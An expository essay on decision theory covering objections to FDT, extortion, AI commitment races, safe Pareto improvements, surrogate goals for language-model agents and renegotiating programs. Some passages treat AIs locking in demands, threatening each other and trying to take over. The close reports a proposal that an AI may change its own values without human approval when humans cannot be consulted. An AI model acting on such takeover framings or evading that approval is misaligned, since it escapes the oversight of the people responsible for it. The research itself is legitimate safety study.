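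### The bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill published a well-known objection to FDT in 2019. In his example, a person has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because it predicted she would take the right one, and it left a note saying so. If it had predicted that she would take the left box, it would have left both empty. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect.

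Under FDT, she should choose left and take the bomb. With a policy of choosing left, she loses nothing unless the predictor errs, while a policy of choosing right almost always costs her $100. Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But MacAskill thought it obvious that a person who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one.

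The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, called this kind of advice insane. He accepted that FDT agents may do better on average, but only because they rarely end up in the bad situations, which doesn't show that they choose well when they are in one.

Defenders of FDT can reply that this is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with different numbers. Out of a trillion trillion people who would choose left, one burns to death and the rest each save $100. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay accepts that it can be right to take a certain loss because of what a predictor would otherwise have foreseen. This reply shows that FDT is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who agrees with Parfit that the hitchhiker should keep her money. MacAskill's principle also implies that she should keep it, at least if she cares only about money and her own life.

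One could also read FDT as a theory of which commitments to have. MacAskill could then agree that a person should bind herself in advance to choose left and still call that choice irrational, as in Parfit's rational irrationality. The two sides would recommend the same preparations, and any predictor would treat their followers the same way if those preparations held. They would still disagree about someone who had made no preparations, because FDT tells her to act as if she had.

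Schwarz suggested that one could also build a successful agent by having it follow CDT but care about other people. Such an agent pays the driver because it wants him to have his money, much as MacIntosh's traveller does. It would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thought such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such situations to become common for AI systems, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

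### What would happen if a procedure had a different output?

The critics also object to the question an agent using FDT has to ask. If a procedure outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so by logical necessity. Asking what would happen if it output "both boxes" for the same input is like asking what would happen if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody has a satisfactory theory of such questions, and they call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula assumes the agent already has the diagram G, and they don't know how she could work it out from observation.

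Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people handle such questions well enough in practice. Mathematicians, for example, reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may well be true. An FDT agent needs only a narrow version of this skill, since she has to ask how other people's predictions would differ if her procedure had a different output. They add that CDT has a similar problem if the world is deterministic, because a CDT agent also has to imagine acts that could never have happened.

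The comparison with CDT is fair, but researchers can often test causal diagrams by changing a variable and seeing what follows. Two people who apply FDT to the same case may draw different diagrams and have no agreed way to decide which is right.

MacAskill raised a related problem about what counts as the same procedure. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If people there use the sign the opposite way, the calculator computes the same sums as ours, but if they use it as we do, it gets every answer wrong. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is correct. FDT's advice can depend on whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure, so MacAskill thought the advice would often be indeterminate.

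He also worried that a tiny change in the predictor's method could reverse FDT's advice. FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor only looks up the agent's nationality, but only one if it models her reasoning in detail, so the advice would have to switch somewhere between these extremes.

One reply is that dependence can come in degrees, for example when a predictor's copy of the agent contains errors. Suppose a predictor models the agent perfectly with probability w and otherwise goes by her nationality. Taking one box then gains her w × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so the advice changes when w is 0.1%. The two options are equally good at that point, so the abrupt change does no harm. For the calculator, a defender can say that only the match with behaviour matters, because a predictor that reads the signs correctly will forecast the right act under either description. This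 helps when the predictor's record is known, but it doesn't tell an agent how much of a mere correlation to count as dependence.

Schwarz gives the example of a man deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children in such a case, the man would probably never have been born, and he is glad to exist. FDT therefore seems to tell him to have the child. A defender can answer that the father had different beliefs and wishes, so FDT need not give the son the same advice. But the example can stipulate that their beliefs and wishes were the same, and the defender then has to accept that FDT tells the son to have the child.

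### Changing the theory that people follow

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, avoids questions about impossible outputs by treating a person's decision theory as something others could change. He imagines a policymaker who can teach everyone the same theory and wants to know which one would leave them best off on average.

Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this standard if people's beliefs are correct and the theory they follow affects their winnings only through what they choose. Newcomb's predictor can break the second condition, because it may notice which theory people follow, perhaps from their eye movements or body language.

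Let Δ be the amount by which teaching people CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Assuming that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, CDT does better when

Δ < x/z.

With $1,000 and $1,000,000, CDT wins only if Δ is below 0.1%. If the predictor is right about both groups with probability p, and would stay as accurate after the teaching, then Δ is 2p − 1 and the threshold for p is the usual 0.5005. Sjölander doesn't analyse FDT, but his result covers any theory that makes everyone take one box, so FDT does as well as EDT here.

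The policymaker can't work out Δ from accuracy alone. Neal's predictor, which sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace, was right 77% of the time. Teaching people a new decision theory doesn't change those facts, so Δ is zero and they would do better with CDT. If a predictor was right only 51% of the time but its forecasts depended on people's decision theories, Δ would be 2% and they would do better with EDT or FDT.

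This standard ranks theories by how good it would be to teach them, so it doesn't answer MacAskill's objection. Someone could want everybody to learn FDT and still think that the woman with the bomb should pay $100. But the designer of an AI system has to decide which theory to teach it or build in.

### Learning from rewards

Many AI systems learn what to do from rewards instead of following a written decision theory. In 2021, James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied what such systems learn when their surroundings respond to a prediction of their policy. They considered value-based learners, which estimate each action's reward and come to favour the actions with the highest estimates. According to Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Bell's group showed that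 these learners can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, which may not be the best ones. A policy is ratifiable if the agent would have no reason to depart from it, given how the world responds to an agent that follows it.

A small repeated version of Newcomb's problem shows why. The transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The learner takes only the opaque box with probability p, and otherwise takes both. The predictor knows p but not what the learner will do in a given round, so it fills the opaque box with probability p. The learner averages 10p dollars when it takes one box and 10p + 1 when it takes both. Taking both always looks $1 better, so the learner does it more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the learner ends up with $1 a round instead of the $10 it could have had by always taking one box.

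If the predictor instead foresaw each individual choice, the learner would find $10 when it took one box and $1 when it took both, so it would learn to take one. What a system learns from its rewards therefore depends on whether the predictor reads its general policy or foresees each choice.

Some problems have no ratifiable choice unless the agent randomizes. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted where he will be. Whichever he expects to do, he has a reason to do the other. Yudkowsky and Soares set the value of survival at $1,000,000 and the cost of the journey at $1,000. A CDT agent following one standard procedure ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay, and he acts as though he had about an even chance of surviving, although he knows that he will die. He would refuse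 to pay $1 for a random coin that Death can't predict, although using it would actually give him an even chance. An FDT agent without the coin stays in Damascus and saves the cost of the journey.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies. Their method, infra-Bayesianism, is for agents that can't put sensible probabilities on every possibility. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses it considers possible and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. In their version of Newcomb's problem, with the same $1 and $10, the predictor reads the probability with which the agent takes one box. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking one box earns 10α on average and always taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy both above and below 0.55.

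This is only modest evidence that a learning agent can escape the trap that Bell and colleagues described. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also didn't face the kind of uncertainty that infra-Bayesian methods are meant to handle. It took one box because it compared policies and took into account that the prediction depended on them, which a simpler program could also do. In the experiments where the agent did learn, it chose between two sources of random rewards, and there was no predictor.

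### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

Language models learn about these problems from what people have written, including philosophers' disagreements. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published questions for testing the models on Newcomb-like problems. Some questions, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, have an answer that every decision theorist would accept. Others ask what the model itself would choose in cases where decision theorists disagree.

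The models' attitudes differed considerably, but each model tended to be consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the questions with agreed answers also tended to favour EDT. This doesn't show that EDT is correct, because those models' training data may have included more of the literature that defends it, or their developers may have trained them in ways that encourage cooperation. It also doesn't show that more capable models will come to agree. A model that understands Newcomb's problem perfectly can still take both boxes, as many philosophers do, and one that learns from rewards may learn to take both when the predictor reads only its policy.

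A model's answers are also imperfect evidence of what it would do. A system can endorse paying the driver on a questionnaire and still keep the money when it gets to town. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system will keep its word needs to know how it acts after it has received the benefit.

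## When both sides predict and both can commit, from 2019

When both sides can predict each other and both can commit, each may try to commit first and leave the other to adjust. This gives each side a reason to commit quickly, perhaps before working out whether the commitment is wise.

### Threatening someone who would refuse

Suppose an extortionist demands 50 from a man and commits to doing him 200 worth of damage if he refuses. Carrying out the threat would cost her 20. If he yields with probability y, her expected gain from making the threat is 50y − 20(1 − y), or 70y − 20. This is positive only if y is above 2/7, or about 0.29, so she won't threaten him if she predicts that he will refuse.

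He may gain from a policy of resisting threats, as Gauthier's fully rational people do, because others who expect him to refuse will seldom threaten him. Refusing still looks foolish once she has made the threat, because he loses 200 instead of 50.

Refusing to yield is a good policy only if the extortionist predicts fairly well. If she is careless, it can lead to large losses. Suppose she threatens only the people she expects to yield, and judges both kinds of people correctly with probability p. Someone who would yield then expects to lose 50p, and someone who would refuse expects to lose 200(1 − p), so refusing is better only when p is above 0.8. If the damage were 5,000, p would have to be above 0.99. By contrast, honesty can be worthwhile even when the driver reads faces barely better than chance.

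People who refuse also protect each other. If she is right 80% of the time and fewer than one person in eleven would yield, then even someone she expects to yield has less than a 29% chance of doing so, and she does better to threaten nobody.

Firmness doesn't protect a person if the extortionist commits before she finds out who would refuse, for example by binding herself to threaten everyone. She might still hold back if she knew most people refuse, but no single person can deter her. Firmness also fails if she gains from carrying out the threat. If ruining the man would earn her 5 because he is a business rival, she will do it even if she is certain he won't pay. He would then do better to hand over the 50.

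A target can try to make an extortionist lose more when a threat fails. The online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* suggests committing to inflict half of any harm back on whoever caused it. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) In the example, this would raise the extortionist's loss from a failed threat from 20 to 120, and she would need a 71% chance of success for the threat to be worth making. But the promise to retaliate is itself a threat, and it deters her only if she learns of it before she has committed herself.

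### Racing to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when each side wants to commit before the other. Kokotajlo says that agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions are both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and yield to any threat that is credible enough. Whichever of two such agents commits first can therefore dictate terms to the other.

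A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, but neither can verify the other's commitment until some time later. Suppose the resource is worth 100, incompatible demands destroy it, and the two sides split it equally if both wait.

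| | The other has not locked in | The other has locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Lock in a demand for 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wait | 50 | 40 |

If the other side has already locked in with probability p, locking in is worth 60(1 − p) and waiting is worth 50(1 − p) + 40p. Locking in is better when p is below 0.2. A side that estimates p at 0.1 expects 54 from locking in and 49 from waiting. But if both sides make this estimate, both lock in and get nothing.

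They failed to consider that the other side might be reasoning the same way. If both understood this, there would be an equilibrium in which each locks in 20% of the time. They would collide only 4% of the time and average 48 each, slightly less than the 50 they would get if neither could lock in. So in this example, the race is disastrous only when the sides underestimate each other's haste.

They can also collide without being greedy. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what bullying is. The first judges demands by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. The second uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose they are dividing 100, but the second AI has no use for more than 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 66.7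 and the second 33.3, while the Nash solution gives each of them 50. The first therefore claims 66.7 and the second claims 50, for a total of 116.7, and each regards the other as the bully.

The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why two sides may not be able to avoid disaster by each promising to withdraw if their demands conflict. Suppose one side demands 60 but will settle for whatever is left if the other has made an incompatible demand. If the other side foresees this, it can safely demand 99. The first side would have done better with an unconditional demand, as long as the other saw it in time. Both sides therefore have a reason to make their demands unconditional, which is what caused the original conflict.

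Thinking longer about the other side can also weaken an agent's position. When two agents are dividing 100, one that discovers the other is locked into demanding 60 will take the remaining 40. If the other agent knows its demand will be discovered, it can safely lock it in. Kokotajlo therefore argued that the order in which agents learn about each other matters more than the order in which they act. Agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each can gain by committing while it still knows little.

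One response is to refuse to look at the other side's commitment. If two drivers are heading towards each other and one puts on a blindfold, the other gains nothing by throwing away his steering wheel. But the blindfolded driver still has to guess whether to swerve, and if both drivers are blindfolded, they can guess wrong and crash.

Kokotajlo thought the problem might be worse for AI systems than for people. People can seldom bind themselves for life, but a program might be able to do so by altering its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily for them, she couldn't make the threat credible.

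### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents that act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. His example was a game in which two players must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding $6, however early they commit to it.

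With this policy, he averages about $3.33 against someone who demands $6 anyway, when he could have had $4 by agreeing. But the policy limits the damage when two sides honestly disagree about fairness. In the bargaining example above, the second AI would accept the first one's claim to 66.7 nearly 75% of the time instead of going to war.

Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but he worried that people might build AIs that don't. Developers might rely on a standard theory such as CDT, or a system might pick up bad habits from its surroundings before it could examine them. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution existed even in principle. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to extend Yudkowsky's answer beyond the one game. Yudkowsky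 said he had only described properties a solution should have and couldn't derive one from first principles.

They also drew different lessons from human history. Dai pointed out that people often give in to threats, and that AIs might learn this from them. Kokotajlo answered that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. He expected AIs to develop similar institutions. Dai feared that exploitation could become much worse, because an exploiter would no longer need its victims' labour. It could demand that they build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over.

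*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offers a more specific solution. It argues that an agent need not hurry, because it only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and it can choose when to read it. The essay proposes that each side commit to a claim and to a graded penalty for conflicting claims.

In its example, both sides claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each begins with 50%, and each loss makes the side that suffers it destroy more of the other's share, until both are left with 47%. If both had claimed 60% under the same kind of rule, each would have kept 20%. The half-point penalty is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent could claim 70% in the hope of meeting someone who had asked for only 30%, and would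 still keep 49% if it was wrong.

In April 2025, the essay's author gave this solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could decide to yield to anyone who made an unconditional demand without knowing the agent would yield. This exception would save the agent from pointless conflicts, and it couldn't encourage demands from people who didn't know about it. But if agents make this exception, those who commit early and in ignorance do best, so the race to commit first may begin again. The author still thought graded penalties could stop a small conflict from becoming a disaster.

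An updateless agent might also seem to have no need to hurry to commit, because when it meets a threat it does whatever it would earlier have wanted to commit to. If its policy is to refuse, it will refuse even after learning that the other side has committed to a demand.

But this works only if the agent's original beliefs were good enough. Suppose two updateless agents each start 90% sure that the other will give way, and each commits to demanding 60 whatever it later learns. When they meet, each discovers that it was wrong, but neither changes its demand. Defenders of updatelessness can reply that sensible original beliefs would allow for such mistakes and favour policies that leave room to learn. However, a policy of yielding whenever the other side turns out to be firm restores the advantage of committing first. The agent therefore has to decide in advance which discoveries should change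 its behaviour, and agents that reason about it are especially hard to anticipate.

Here too, it is hard to decide how much knowledge an agent should set aside. If it takes into account threats that others have already made, its best policy may be to give in, but if it sets aside too much, it may choose a policy that is obviously foolish in the actual world. Kokotajlo added that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents may also race to become updateless. He had once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad that he couldn't really commit to it.

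### Sharing secrets on conditions

Most of the proposed remedies use commitments that depend on what the other side has committed to, as in a program equilibrium. But readable code makes threats as credible as promises, so it may also make aggressive commitments more attractive, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, also treats commitment as useful for both cooperation and extortion.

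Some conflicts happen because one side knows something that the other doesn't. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. The first country knows whether it is strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. A war is therefore worth 50 to it if it is strong and 10 if it is weak. The second country thinks there is a 40% chance that the first is strong. If the second country offers 50, it always avoids war and keeps 50. If it offers 10, only a weak opponent accepts. The second country then keeps 90 if the first is weak and expects 10 from a war if the first is strong, which averages 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10, or 58. It therefore offers 10 and fights a war 40% of the time.

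A strong country would like to prove its strength, but the proof might reveal military plans that its opponent could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studied agents that can disclose private information conditionally. In this example, the strong country's program would reveal its plans only to a program that was bound to offer 60 in return and not to exploit what it learned. The strong country would then get 60 instead of 50, and its opponent would get 40 instead of 10.

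DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem giving conditions under which such commitments can produce efficient outcomes without a mediator. They also showed how programs could carry out the scheme so that nobody gains more than a small amount by deviating. In the war example, the strong country must be able to prove what it discloses, and each side must be able to read the other's program. They must also agree on a settlement. The strong country would accept anything above 50 and its opponent would concede up to 90, so they could still make incompatible demands.

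### Making conflict less harmful

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were, so they don't have to agree on who should get what. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022), which considers people who have representatives play a game for them. By default, each person tells their representative to do as well as possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer asked whether the people could jointly give different instructions, such as to ignore some options or value outcomes differently, and be sure to benefit even if they had no idea how the representatives would play.

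*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory. They could tell their representatives to settle the dispute by a lottery that gives each party the same chance of getting the territory as the war would have. Both would be better off without the fighting. But the representatives have to bargain as if they still faced a damaging war. Otherwise they would have less reason to compromise, and disputes would reach the lottery more often than they would have led to war.

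A surrogate goal applies this idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who makes her AI agent care about preventing other people from burning their own money. An extortionist can then threaten to burn his own money instead of threatening to hurt her.

Suppose the extortionist's usual threat succeeds half the time. She gains 50 when it works and loses 20 when it fails, so she expects to gain 15. Her target loses 50 when he gives in and 200 when he doesn't, so he loses 125 on average. Now suppose the target's agent would give in just as often to a threat to burn 19 of her own money. The extortionist expects to gain 15.5 from this threat, so she prefers it. The target still gives up 50 half the time, but failed threats no longer hurt him, so his average loss falls to 25.

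The agent must care about the burning exactly as much as it cares about real harm. If it cared less, the extortionist would go back to threatening the target, and if it cared more, she could extort more from him than before. The extortionist must also be able to tell that the agent has the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways of giving language-model agents a surrogate goal, using prompts, fine-tuning (further training on examples), and scaffolding (software around the model that controls what it receives and what happens to its answers). The methods that used scaffolding or fine-tuning worked better than simply telling the model to treat the two kinds of threat alike, and the scaffolding methods worked best.

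### Agreements that outsiders can check

An agent's values are hard to verify, especially when the agent is a person or a government. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, looked for safe improvements that others could verify afterwards from the players' actions, so that courts or reputation could enforce them.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or with its navy. If both send their navies, they fight an expensive war. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's territory, but a country does worse by making the larger claim, whatever the other does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that neither country would make this claim without an agreement.

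Each country may expect to get nearly 5 by sending its navy while the other backs down, and no single deal can give both that much. Instead, they agree to play a "token game" and decide in advance what they will actually do for each outcome of the game. Each then secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together.

| What the countries write | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
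|---|---|---|
| Both write "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First writes "navy", second "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First writes "announce", second "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one, plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5 for the last case, but their formula gives −4.) The agreement uses lotteries over real actions to produce these payoffs. For example, if the first country writes "navy" and the second writes "announce", the first has a two-thirds chance of taking the whole seaway, and otherwise the second takes it. The winner gets 8 and the loser −1, so the first country averages 5 and the second averages 2. If both write "navy", they toss a coin to decide whether to fight or to settle the dispute by diplomacy.

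Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change either country's reasons for choosing one option over the other. A country that would have sent its navy should therefore write "navy", and whatever happens, neither country does worse than it would have without the agreement. This argument assumes that players ignore options that are worse whatever the others do, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is plausible for players who calculate carefully, but a government might well be bolder if it knew that a clash meant only a 50% chance of war. The countries must also carry out the lottery's result, even when it means giving up the seaway.

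*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to an outsider who can choose which game other people will play. Whether Alice and Bob would be better off playing Chicken or receiving $5 each may depend on how they would play Chicken. But the outsider can sometimes show that one game would turn out better than another without knowing how they would play either.

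Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let the players burn money, pay each other or deal with an outside bettor. Suppose two drivers playing Chicken each lose 9 if both dare and each get 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. They write down their choices as before, but agree that if both write "dare", they will both swerve and pay the bettor 24, split equally. Each driver then gets 3 from swerving and pays 12, for a loss of 9, the same as in a crash.

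The bettor pays for this chance in advance. In the equilibrium where each driver dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the bettor should be willing to pay up to 24/36, or two-thirds. If the drivers split this equally, each gains a third whatever happens, and neither has a new reason to dare or swerve. But they mustn't make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by promising to dare more often. They also shouldn't learn the price until they have played, because they could infer from it how likely the bettor thought they were to dare.

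Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested all their methods except the outside bettor on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Safe improvements were much more common when token games could include payments. But payments tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, because each could ask for a larger share of the gains.

### Programs that renegotiate

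If two sides can't agree on how to divide something, they may also be unable to agree on how to make their conflict less harmful. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution for programs that can read each other's code.

In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their employers. Meeting in slot 1 gives the first employer 3 and the second 1, and slot 2 reverses these payoffs. Slot 3 gives each of them 1, and both get nothing if the assistants choose different slots. Each employer might think the other's assistant will probably give way, and so submit a program that always insists on the slot that employer prefers. If both do this, the meeting never happens.

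A renegotiation program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate. If not, it acts as it would have done anyway.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their original instructions.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes one that is at least as good for both employers.
4. If the proposals match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise they follow their original instructions.

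Here both programs could propose slot 3. Neither employer has to soften the original demand, so being willing to renegotiate leaves neither worse off as long as nobody punishes it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume the employers are certain that nobody will. A program must respond to one that renegotiates just as it would have responded to that program's original instructions, unless the two agree on an improvement.

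The programs could still fail to agree if one proposed slot 1 and the other slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of outcomes, which can depend on what the other program accepts. A fixed rule then picks an outcome that both accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that each employer would be willing to add some outcomes that guarantee both employers a minimum payoff. Each employer's minimum is their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither employer can do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1 for each.

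The first employer can safely accept slot 3 because it gives the second employer a payoff of only 1, the same as agreeing to slot 1 would have. The second employer therefore gains nothing by holding out for slot 3. This reasoning also requires that nobody punishes a program for adding such outcomes to its set.

The guaranteed minimum can be very low. When two sides divide 100, it is zero for each side, because giving everything to the other is efficient. This guarantee wouldn't help in the race where both sides demanded 60 and got nothing, but it would if the conflict also did damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. If they disagree, the default result is that one of them sets off a doomsday device. Through their programs, the AIs could agree that both will still try to take over, but without using such devices.

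DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each program can read the other's code exactly and recognize that the other program is written to renegotiate. Zhu and colleagues object that revealing code may be impractical and that different systems may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

### What could still go wrong

A safe improvement makes everyone better off if their demands stay the same, but people who expect a milder conflict may demand more, which can leave everyone worse off. In the race to demand 60 of 100, suppose a collision leaves each side with 20 instead of nothing. Locking in is now better than waiting if the chance that the other side has already locked in is below one-third, up from one-fifth. In the equilibrium where both sides lock in with the same probability, collisions rise from 4% to 11%, and each side's average falls from 48 to about 46.7.

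The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to join in a safe improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. In one tentative version of this condition, an agent's demands must not depend on whether the other side will participate. In the other, they must not depend on whether the agent expects the other side to participate. The agenda leaves open which version agents would insist on and how AI developers could satisfy them.

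The answer affects when an agent should adopt a surrogate goal. An agent that adopts the goal first will care about the threats its later demands might provoke, so it has a reason to keep those demands reasonable. It has less reason for restraint if it sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later deflect any threats. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. The Center also wants to know whether the renegotiation results still hold when one side moves first, or when agents have different beliefs about how others will respond.

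The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe improvements by default, but worries that people or earlier AIs could accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but if a war between AIs killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception that lets the AI adopt one when it cannot consult humans.
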